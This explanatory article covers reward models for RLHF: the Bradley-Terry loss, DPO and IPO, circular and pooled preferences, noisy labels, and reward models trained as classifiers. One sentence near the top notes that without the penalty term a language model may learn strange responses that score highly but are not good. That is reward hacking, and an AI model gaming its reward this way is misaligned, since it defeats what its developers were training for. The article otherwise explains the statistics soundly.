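The reward model was a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. The team removed the final layer, which normally predicts the next word, so that the model output a single number r(q, a) for a prompt q and a response a.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. If π(a|q) is the probability that the language model gives response a, and π₀ is the model before this step, training maximises the average of

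r(q, a) − β log(π(a|q) / π₀(a|q)).

The second term penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The scores are only reliable for responses similar to the ones that people compared, so without the penalty the language model may learn to produce strange responses that score highly but are not good. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

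Using a reward model doesn't require reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the language model on responses selected this way.

### The loss and its gradient

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model. A rater prefers response a to response a′ with probability σ(r(q, a) − r(q, a′)). Write Δ for the winner's score minus the loser's. The loss for one comparison is

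−log σ(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ)).

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice, so minimising it over many comparisons is maximum likelihood estimation. The derivative of σ(Δ) is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), so the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is

−(1 − σ(Δ)).

Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down with equal force. This force equals the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong outcome, so a pair that the model already predicts correctly with 99% confidence has almost no effect.

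Suppose a reward model has two features: whether a response answers the question (1 or 0) and its length in hundreds of words. Both weights start at 0.5. A rater prefers a 100-word response that answers the question to a 300-word response that doesn't. The features differ by 1 and −2, and the model gave the wrong outcome a probability of 0.62. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight changes by 0.1 × 0.62 × 1 and the second by 0.1 × 0.62 × (−2):

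| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on answering the question | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Weight on length | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Winner's score | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Loser's score | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Probability of the rater's choice | 38% | 45% |
| Loss | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The winner's score fell, even though the comparison pushed it up, because both responses are scored with the same weight on length. The loss depends only on the winner's score minus the loser's, and that difference grew because the loser's score fell further.

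This calculation is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) writes the score as w·φ(q, a), where φ is the network's last internal representation of the text and w is a list of weights. The loss becomes −log σ(w·z), where z is the winner's representation minus the loser's. This differs from textbook logistic regression only in that every example is labeled "positive" and there is no intercept, which would cancel in the subtraction. Training the whole network changes φ too, but the loss has the same form.

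### From roast pork to chatbots

The 1952 tasting experiment has the same form. Fang and colleagues explain that the original Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression in which each item has its own feature, equal to 1 if the item comes first in the pair, −1 if it comes second and 0 if it is absent. The weights are the items' scores, so the experiment's three diets have three scores. A reward model instead calculates the score from an item's content, so, like a classifier, it also works for new items.

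*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this approach to deep reinforcement learning. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip. They could also call the two clips equally good, which counted as half a win for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. A network predicted a reward for every moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum of these rewards. Christiano and colleagues liken these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

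People took three to five seconds to make each comparison, and between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough to learn most of the tasks. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

Others then applied the method to text, starting with tasks such as summarisation. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. Their labellers preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In a separate test, reward models predicted 72% of the choices of labellers who had supplied the training data and 70% of the choices of other labellers. Two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, so the reward models could hardly have scored much higher.

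### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

RLHF is now one of several training stages. According to Lambert, developers first fine-tune a model on example responses, then use preferences to improve qualities that are hard to specify, such as tone and style. They also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for tasks like mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so they don't need comparisons. A reward model is still useful for tasks like writing a letter of condolence, because no program can check whether the letter is good.

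An alternative to an ordinary reward model is a generative judge, a language model that reads two responses, writes a critique and names the better one. Lambert reports that these judges tend to trail ordinary reward models on benchmarks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, instead describe them as more accurate and robust, but also found that 20–30% of the judges' correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. With only two possible verdicts, a judge can often be right by luck. Comparison data is still useful for generative judges, because they are usually trained with a reward for matching people's choices.

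Ordinary reward models exaggerate raters' preference for longer responses. In public datasets, raters chose the longer response 56–63% of the time, according to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). The reward model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained picked the right response only 42% of the time when the wrong one was longer or more heavily formatted, which is worse than guessing. They estimated how each training pair affected such errors, reweighted the pairs and trained again. Accuracy on these hard cases rose to 57%, but it fell from 88% to 74% when the right response was the longer or more heavily formatted one.

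### A constant for every prompt

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a maths question at 3 and 1, and two poems written for another prompt at −2 and −4. In both cases it predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. Adding 10 to both poems' scores leaves the gap between them at 2, so the prediction and the loss stay the same. But both poems now score above the maths answers instead of below them.

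Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons can't determine any constant c(q) added to all the scores for prompt q. Each prompt can have a different constant, so more is unknown here than on Thurstone's scale, which lacks only a single zero. In practice the network's structure and starting weights settle the constants. A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean that a response is good, or that it is better than a response that scores 2 on another prompt.

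This does no harm in the usual applications. Best-of-N sampling compares responses to one prompt, so the constant cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that reinforcement learning with the penalty described above leads to the same best language model whatever the constants are. Some training algorithms remove the constants. One that Lambert describes generates several responses to each prompt and subtracts from each score the average score of the others. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by the same number so that the contractors' own responses averaged zero. This is a convention and doesn't change the differences between prompts.

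The loss also treats "slightly better" and "far better" alike. For Llama 2, Meta had raters say how much better one response was and replaced Δ with Δ − m, where the margin m was larger for clearer preferences. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank at larger scale. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a margin calculated from the model's own predictions was still useful for judging role-play.

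### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used the missing constant to do away with the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, starts from a known result. For a given reward, the language model that maximises the reward minus the penalty is

π(a|q) = π₀(a|q) exp(r(q, a)/β) / Z(q),

where Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

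r(q, a) = β log(π(a|q) / π₀(a|q)) + β log Z(q).

Z(q) is a sum over all possible responses, so nobody can compute it. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss ignores such terms. Putting this reward into the loss therefore gives

−log σ(β log(π(w|q)/π₀(w|q)) − β log(π(l|q)/π₀(l|q))),

where w is the winner and l the loser. Everything in this formula is a probability that a language model can compute. One can train the language model on comparisons directly, with no reward model and no need to generate new responses along the way.

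If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's, the implied reward gap is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a rater prefers the winner. A 73% chance requires a gap of 1, so the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's has to grow by a factor of about 22,000. For responses hundreds of words long, this takes only a small change in the probability of each word. The loss again depends only on the gap, so the winner's probability can fall during training if the loser's falls faster.

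In tests with language models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. Its implicit reward is still a Bradley-Terry reward, so the objections below also apply to DPO.

### Preferences that run in a circle

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the gaps between response scores add up. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C 84% of the time. There are n(n − 1)/2 win probabilities among n responses, but the model has only n − 1 free gaps to fit them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows which preference data the model can represent.

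A Bradley-Terry model can't represent circular preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that one person's choices can also be circular if a different quality stands out in each pair.

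One remedy is a general preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the winner without scoring either one. This leaves no score to maximise, so researchers treat training as a game between two language models. They aim for a language model that wins at least half its comparisons against any other. In the example, it would give each of the three responses a third of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* credits this approach, called Nash learning from human feedback, to Munos and colleagues.

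How much the problem matters depends on how common circles are, and the collection method can hide them. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers for rankings, and a ranking can't contain a circle, so circles in their data could only arise between labellers. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a result on learning from mixed groups that separates error due to the model's limits from error due to circles in the pooled preferences. A larger network reduces only the first kind. Developers may still reasonably prefer scores, because scoring 100 responses takes 100 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 4,950.

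### Raters who want different things

Pooling comparisons from different raters causes problems even when the preferences don't form a cycle. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on the pooled comparisons therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

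Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons, because the comparisons record which option each user prefers and not how much the user gains or loses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores put responses in the order of their Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a separate score for each response. Under this rule, an irrelevant option can change the result. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A:

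| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would have won, so the result depends partly on which responses the developers sampled. Raters can also have a reason to misreport their preferences. In this example, someone who prefers A to B could help A by voting for C over B, even if they prefer B to C.

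More comparisons can't fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone. Pairwise comparisons also don't show which groups of raters exist. If half of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The pairs also split evenly if the halves rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, although everyone now ranks A in the middle instead of B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that telling such populations apart requires rankings of three or more responses.

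The Borda count ranks responses in the same order as average benefit if the differences between raters are random and similar for every response. It also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students in the example but could be a safeguard elsewhere.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each response in place of one number. They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, often exploit the conflict between these aims. The test measured how often a reward model preferred the harmful response:

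| Comparisons used | Score used | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Average of the predicted range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Bottom 1% of the predicted range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range helped only when the researchers used its lower end, which penalises responses that raters disagree about. This penalty is sensible for dangerous requests, but it could make things worse for questions about the Pell Grant, because raters disagree about those responses too.

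Luo and colleagues instead split the single score into many. They take the differences between the representations of winners and losers and find the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction acts as a separate reward model, and a few comparisons from a new user determine how to combine them. One direction picked the more humorous response 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a single score. However, this direction was the best of 100 on a small test set, so some of the gain is probably luck.

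### Preferences that look certain

If raters always prefer one response to another, the loss has no minimum, because widening the gap between the two rewards always lowers it. The loss is 0.13 at a gap of 2, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. Most pairs in a real dataset have only one judgement, so even a preference that would split 60 to 40 among many raters looks unanimous.

This undermines the penalty in DPO, because an infinite gap means that the loser's probability should be zero, however large β is. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model's scores usually stay finite, partly because developers train it for only one pass through the data. The penalty can then still have an effect.

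Azar and colleagues trace the problem to what DPO maximises. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that their general goal is to maximise the average of some increasing function of the win probability, minus the usual penalty. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO corresponds to using the log-odds as that function. Raising a win probability from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, so DPO favours making near-certain wins even more certain. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the win probability itself, which can't exceed 1. In training, this becomes a squared loss that pulls the gap between the two log-ratios in the DPO formula towards 1/(2β). With β at 0.1 the target is 5, and the loss penalises going past it as much as falling short. IPO also doesn't need the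 Bradley-Terry model.

### Flipped judgements

Raters sometimes click the wrong button or misread a response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters choose the lower-scoring response fairly often when the scores are close, but only about once in 22,000 comparisons when the scores differ by 10. One mistake at that gap can affect training more than many ordinary comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never leaves the range from 5% to 95%. A common alternative, label smoothing, treats each judgement as 90% a win for the winner and 10% a win for the loser. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use a correction that also appears in the theory of noisy labels. If a known share ε of judgements is flipped, their loss is

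((1 − ε) × (loss as recorded) − ε × (loss with winner and loser swapped)) / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the flips, this equals the loss on the true judgements. As with Pcomp, the derivation solves two linear equations to undo a known mixture. These are the values of the four losses, with ε at 10% for the last two:

| Winner's score minus loser's | Ordinary loss | 10% random answers | Label smoothing | Unbiased correction |
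|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | −1.25 |

Allowing for random answers limits the effect of any one wrong answer. The label smoothing loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2 and rises beyond that, which keeps the gap from growing without limit. The unbiased correction simplifies to log(1 + exp(−Δ)) − εΔ/(1 − 2ε), which falls without limit as the gap grows. The uncorrected Pcomp estimator has the same flaw.

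Chowdhury and colleagues argue for their loss because the other two are biased estimates of the true loss. But with enough data, the version with random answers also recovers the right scores if its noise rate is right, because it models the flipped data correctly. Label smoothing doesn't, because it further shrinks score gaps that the flips have already shrunk.

In experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's dataset, the corrected version of DPO beat both ordinary DPO and label smoothing when Chowdhury and colleagues added random flips. They also prove that the error grows by a factor of at most about 1/(1 − 2ε), which matches the increase in error from randomised response. Developers know the flip rate exactly in randomised response because they choose it, but they have to estimate it for human error. Chowdhury and colleagues pick the value that works best on held-out data.

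Under the conditions of the Borda result, flips at a constant rate do not change the order of the fitted scores, because they pull each response's average share of wins towards one half by the same factor. Real mistakes are less regular. If raters tend to choose longer responses because they haven't read them carefully, the flips favour longer responses, and correcting for a single flip rate does not remove that bias.

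## How is the reward model related to the classifier?

A reward model and a classifier can learn the same function. Suppose raters judge two items separately and name a winner only when exactly one seems positive. An item's Bradley-Terry reward is then the log-odds of its positive confidence, η(x), plus a constant. Other ways of choosing can still give the same ranking, but the gaps between scores differ, and some uses of the scores depend on those gaps.

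### Three link functions from one process

Take two items, x and x′, with positive confidences η and η′. A judge gives each item a hidden label, independently of the other, so x is positive with probability η and x′ with probability η′. The chance that only x is positive is

a = η(1 − η′),

and the chance that only x′ is positive is

b = η′(1 − η).

The judge then names a winner without revealing the labels. The link function depends on which pairs the judge keeps.

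If the judge keeps only pairs whose labels differ, and the positive item wins, x wins with probability

a / (a + b).

Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − η)(1 − η′) turns this into o/(o + o′), where o = η/(1 − η) and o′ = η′/(1 − η′) are the odds that each item is positive. This equals σ(log o − log o′), which is the Bradley-Terry model with the log-odds as the reward.

A judge could instead keep every pair and toss a coin when the labels agree. Then x wins with probability a + (1 − a − b)/2. Since a − b = η − η′, this is

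(1 + η − η′) / 2.

Researchers call this a linear link in work on duelling bandits, algorithms that look for the best option by comparing two at a time. The Pcomp labeller would produce the same link by reversing wrongly ordered pairs.

Under the Pcomp rule of Feng and colleagues, the first item drawn wins unless only the second is positive, in which case the labeller discards the pair. When x comes first, the pair survives with probability 1 − b. When x′ comes first, it survives with probability 1 − a. Both orders are equally likely, so x wins this share of the surviving pairs:

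(1 − b) / (2 − a − b).

| η and η′ | x wins, differing labels only | x wins, coin toss for equal labels | x wins, Pcomp rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 85.7% | 65.0% | 59.5% |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 77.8% | 65.0% | 60.3% |
| 0.10 and 0.01 | 91.7% | 54.5% | 52.4% |

All three rules favour the item with the higher confidence, because a is larger than b exactly when η is larger than η′. The rules differ most when positives are rare. In the last row, one comment is ten times as likely to be toxic as the other. The more likely one wins 11 times out of 12 if the judge drops pairs with equal labels, but only slightly more than half the time under the other rules, because usually neither comment is toxic.

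Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the wrong kind of comparison therefore distorts the scores. For confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, the true gap in log-odds is 1.79, but a model fitted to the 65.0% would give a gap of 0.62, and one fitted to the 59.5% would give 0.38.

Hamilton and colleagues describe the first rule as a sudden-death shoot-out, in which two teams take one shot each per round until only one of them scores. They also consider a longer contest, in which a team needs a lead of m successes to win. This multiplies the gap in log-odds by m. If a judge kept labelling the same two items until one had a lead of two, the judge would choose an item with a confidence of 0.9 over one with 0.6 about 97% of the time. The rewards would then be twice the log-odds, so their scale depends on how large a lead the judge requires.

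The first rule also connects the reward model directly to classification, because every winner is positive and every loser is negative. If the judge draws the items at random from the population, the winners are a sample of positives and the losers an equally large sample of negatives. An ordinary classifier trained on them learns the log-odds of η(x) minus the log-odds of the class prior, π₊, which is the Bradley-Terry reward with a particular additive constant. The classification risk is also easy to estimate by weighting the winners' average loss by π₊ and the losers' by π₋, without the negative terms that Pcomp needs.

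Real raters probably don't label both items in their heads and discard the pairs whose labels agree. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the same link without any classes in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. In their model, each rater sees a response's true reward plus a personal bias and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution, this gives the Bradley-Terry model, while a normal distribution gives Thurstone's. So a good fit to the Bradley-Terry model doesn't prove that the rewards are the log-odds of belonging to some class.

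### Judges with different standards

The hidden-label process also explains how comparisons can remove differences in strictness. Give each judge a personal standard c, and suppose the judge approves item x with probability σ(r(x) − c). The log-odds of approval are r(x) − c for one item and r(x′) − c for the other. If only pairs with differing labels count, x wins with probability

σ((r(x) − c) − (r(x′) − c)) = σ(r(x) − r(x′)).

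The standard has disappeared. Here are three judges looking at items with rewards of 2 and 0:

| Judge's standard c | Approves x | Approves x′ | Labels differ | x wins, differing labels only | x wins, coin toss for equal labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (lenient) | 98% | 88% | 13% | 88% | 55% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 61% | 88% | 73% |
| 4 (strict) | 12% | 2% | 13% | 88% | 55% |

If a judge tosses a coin when two items get equal labels, the judge's standard still affects the comparisons. Very lenient and very strict judges choose almost at random, though they still favour the better item. The Pcomp rule has the same drawback.

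This model of a judge comes from educational testing, where the Rasch model (1960) gives a candidate's probability of passing a test as σ(ability − difficulty). Hamilton and colleagues credit Andrich (1978) with pointing out that the difficulty cancels if we consider only tests that exactly one of two candidates passed. In the table above, the items correspond to candidates and the judges to tests. Medical researchers use the same cancellation in conditional logistic regression, where comparing each patient with a matched healthy person removes the effect of whatever the two have in common.

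*Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (Yang and Ma, 2024) uses the cancellation to analyse yes-or-no answers. The method randomly pairs the items each person answered, keeps the pairs with different answers and fits a Bradley-Terry model to them. Each answer appears in only one pair, so the comparisons are independent. Estimating each person's standard along with the item scores would add an unknown for every person, so with a fixed number of items, the estimated scores could stay wrong however many people took part.

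Random pairing wastes some information because it ignores most of the possible pairs. Yang and Ma therefore repeat it with different random pairs and average the results. They simulated 10,000 people who each answered about 5 of 50 items. With enough repetitions, the average was at least as accurate as an older method that uses all the pairs at once.

Someone with a file of old moderation decisions could do the same thing. If each moderator labelled many comments, pairing comments labelled by the same moderator would give comparisons that don't depend on how strict that moderator was. Pairs with equal labels would have to be dropped, but if no comment's score is more than 3 points from the moderator's standard, at least 9% of pairs will have different labels.

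The cancellation removes differences between judges only if they are constant shifts. If one judge is more erratic than another, that judge approves an item with probability σ(k(r(x) − c)), where k is smaller. The standard c still cancels, but k remains. Disagreements about what makes an item good also remain, because those judges have different rewards r.

### One comparison per response

Sun and colleagues ask why the Bradley-Terry model works for reward models. In its traditional uses, each competitor plays many matches. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, 130 language models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. Estimating separate scores for N competitors from random pairs requires a number of comparisons at least proportional to N log N. Preference data for reward models typically contains N/2 comparisons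 for N responses, because each response appears only once.

Fitting a separate score to each of these responses would be useless, because every winner has won all its comparisons and would get an infinite score. Fang and colleagues explain that a reward model avoids this problem by using one scoring function for all responses. What it learns from one pair carries over to similar responses, even if no chain of comparisons connects them.

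Sun and colleagues prove that this can work for a neural network that reads an embedding, a list of numbers representing the prompt and response. If the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, the network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error shrinks at best in proportion to

n^(−2s/(2s + d)),

where s measures the smoothness of the reward and d is the number of dimensions of the embedding. This is a very slow rate for realistic embeddings. With s = 2 and d = 1,000, halving the error would take more than 10⁷⁵ times as many comparisons. The theorem shows that a shared function can make up for sparse comparisons, but it can't explain why tens of thousands of comparisons are enough in practice. Presumably the rewards that people care about depend on the embedding in a much simpler way than the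 theorem allows for.

The proof also shows that an error in a predicted probability p produces an error in the reward gap about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. This factor is 4 for an evenly matched pair and 101 for a pair in which one response wins 99% of the time, so evenly matched pairs are more informative about the size of the gap. Sun and colleagues conclude that raters should compare responses with fairly similar rewards.

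### Order consistency

Often the exact rewards don't matter. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and a model scores them 1, 10 and 11. Choosing the response with the highest score gives the same result either way. Sun and colleagues call this property order consistency. A learned reward r̂ is order-consistent with the true reward r if, for any two responses with different true rewards,

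(r̂(q, a) − r̂(q′, a′)) × (r(q, a) − r(q′, a′)) > 0.

In other words, r̂ is a strictly increasing function of r. They propose this as the goal of reward modelling, instead of accurate probabilities for each comparison.

Nobody observes the true order of the responses, only raters' noisy choices. Sun and colleagues assume that raters pick the better response with a probability that rises from 1/2 towards 1 as the gap in true reward grows. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are special cases of this assumption. Sun and colleagues then prove that a model whose predictions match nearly all the raters' choices must also get most of the true order right.

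This guarantee requires unusually good data. For example, if the model disagrees with at most 0.25% of the choices and the raters are at least 97.4% reliable on every pair, the theorem guarantees that the model puts at least 75% of pairs in the right order. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so no reward model could match 99.75% of their choices.

A model can learn the true ranking from noisy raters by agreeing with them as often as possible, as long as the better response always wins more than half the time. This assumes unlimited data and a flexible enough model. For example, if 60% of raters prefer the better of two responses, a model that ranks it first agrees with 60% of the choices, and a model that ranks it second agrees with 40%.

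### A classifier used as a reward model

If a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, it can be trained in other ways. Sun and colleagues train the naive classifier from the work on Pcomp, with winners as positives and losers as negatives, and use its log-odds as the reward. The classifier's cut-off is misplaced, but this doesn't matter because choosing the best of several responses doesn't require a cut-off.

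The formulas for the three link functions show how this classifier differs from a standard reward model. Let the classifier give the winner a probability η of being positive and the loser a probability η′. Its logistic loss on the pair is

−log η − log(1 − η′) = −log a.

Suppose the classifier assigns probability a to the winner being good and the loser bad, and probability b to the reverse. Its loss is −log a, because it has to predict both labels. The Bradley-Terry loss is −log(a/(a + b)), which is never larger, because the model only has to predict which item won, given that the labels differ. It is therefore not penalized for scoring two good responses highly.

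*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) extends the same loss to more than two labels, without presenting it as a classifier of winners and losers. Its model predicts the probability that a response receives each of several quality ratings. The probability that one response beats another is the probability that its rating is higher. With only two ratings, good and bad, this probability is a, and the method reduces to Sun and colleagues' classifier. The version with more ratings was 2.9% to 7.4% more accurate than earlier reward models on benchmarks.

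With enough data, the classifier's output for a response is the chance that the response beats a randomly chosen rival. Sun and colleagues prove that the log-odds of winning are at least

r(x) − C,

where C is the logarithm of the average of exp(r) over the rivals. *ThoughtProbe* (2025), which uses a classifier to guide a language model's reasoning, gives the same bound and concludes that the classifier preserves the order of the rewards.

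The bound alone doesn't guarantee that classifier scores and rewards put responses in the same order. If C is 0 and two responses have rewards of 3 and 0, classifier scores of 4 and 5 satisfy the bound but reverse the order. The order is preserved because all responses are compared with the same mix of rivals, so a response with a higher reward has a better chance of winning against each rival and therefore overall.

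The gaps still change. Suppose half of all rivals have a reward of −3 and half have a reward of 3:

| True reward | Chance of winning | Classifier's score (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.00 |
| 3 | 74.9% | 1.09 |
| 6 | 97.6% | 3.71 |

The two steps of 3 points have become steps of 1.09 and 2.62.

### Rivals that answer the same prompt

In ordinary preference data, responses to different prompts are compared with different alternatives. Suppose that for one prompt, a response with a reward of 3 is compared with one with a reward of 2, and for another prompt, a response with a reward of 0 is compared with one with a reward of −1. The higher-reward response in each pair leads by one point, so it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a classifier that estimates these chances correctly gives both of these responses the same score. It also scores the response with a reward of 0 above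 the one with a reward of 2, which has only a 27% chance of being preferred.

This would be harmless if the classifier treated each prompt separately, since selection only compares responses to the same prompt. But a model that shares weights between prompts can also make errors within a prompt. Suppose the reward in this example is a measure of accuracy, with a weight of 1. A Bradley-Terry model subtracts the two accuracies in each pair, gets a difference of 1 both times and recovers the weight of 1. A logistic classifier whose only input is the accuracy of a single response gets a weight of about 0.19. Accuracy hardly predicts winning in its training data, because a fairly accurate response lost to a more accurate one and a poor response beat a worse one.

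Now suppose that clarity also counts, with a true weight of 1, and that it varies equally for every prompt, so the classifier's weight on clarity stays near 1. Of two responses to a prompt, one is a point more accurate and the other is half a point clearer. The true reward is 0.5 higher for the more accurate response, but the classifier scores the clearer one about 0.3 higher.

A classifier that also reads the prompt can avoid this error by learning what level of accuracy is normal for that kind of prompt. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't have to learn this, because anything two responses to the same prompt share cancels when their scores are subtracted.

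### Comparing responses to different prompts

Sun and colleagues propose letting raters compare responses to different prompts. All responses would then be compared against the same mix of other responses, as the classifier requires. These comparisons would also determine the constant for each prompt, which the usual comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot.

Sun and colleagues argue that raters would make fewer mistakes if they compared responses to different prompts. Two responses by the same language model to the same prompt are often about equally good. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, because some prompts also get better answers than others. Sun and colleagues prove that comparing across prompts makes raters' choices more accurate on average, under fairly general assumptions about how rewards are distributed.

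For example, suppose rewards for the same prompt are normally distributed with a variance of 1, the average rewards of different prompts have a variance of 3, and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. By Sun and colleagues' figures, raters would be right about 67.5% of the time when comparing two responses to the same prompt. For responses to different prompts, where the total variance is 4, they would be right about 77.8% of the time.

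But the extra accuracy comes from differences between prompts, which account for three quarters of the variance here. Learning that a good answer to an easy question beats a bad answer to a hard one does little to help choose between two answers to the hard question. The proposal also conflicts with the earlier advice to compare responses with similar rewards. A wide gap between rewards makes the order of the responses more reliable, but the size of the gap can be measured better when it is narrow.

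People may also find such comparisons difficult. It is not obvious what it means for a recipe to be better than a proof, or whether raters would agree. Sun and colleagues' theory assumes that all rewards lie on one scale and that only the size of the gap between two rewards affects how often raters make mistakes.

### The results of 12,000 runs

Sun and colleagues tested these ideas in more than 12,000 training runs. Responses came from three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without fine-tuning on answers by GPT-4. The prompts came from Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing "golden" reward model replaced human raters and selected the better response with probability σ(k × gap). The researchers varied k to produce error rates from 5% to 38%, and varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000.

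They trained three kinds of reward model on fixed embeddings: a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same network as a classifier, and a classifier made of decision trees (LightGBM). Each run took less than half an hour on one processor core. To evaluate a reward model, they used it to choose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt and measured how much the golden reward improved over the language model's usual responses.

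The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model, and with the noise setting fixed at k = 1, they did better at every dataset size. The noise level mattered more than the dataset size. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the choices were wrong, but its performance fell faster as errors became more common. Human preference data usually contains more than 10% disagreement, which would favour the classifiers if human errors resemble the simulated ones.

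The simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a wrong link function can't explain why the Bradley-Terry reward model did worse than the classifier. With limited, noisy data, a method based on the right model can still do worse than a cruder one. One possible reason the ranking reversed is that the classifier ignores what each item was compared with, and that information is more useful when the choices are reliable.

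Comparing responses to different prompts also improved the results. To find out why, Sun and colleagues generated ten responses per prompt and used the golden model to pick pairs. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses, training on same-prompt comparisons often produced reward models that barely helped, and comparing across prompts improved them substantially. When they paired the best response with the worst, comparing across prompts made little difference. Randomly chosen pairs had gaps in score about as small as the middle-ranked pairs, so the usual way of collecting data may have the same problem.

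These results may not hold in practice. The golden model scores each response on its own, so it can compare a recipe with a proof as easily as it can compare two recipes. Developers usually train such models on same-prompt comparisons, so part of what the new reward models learned across prompts may have been an accidental result of how the golden model was trained. The tests also used small models on fixed embeddings, whereas developers normally fine-tune a whole language model.

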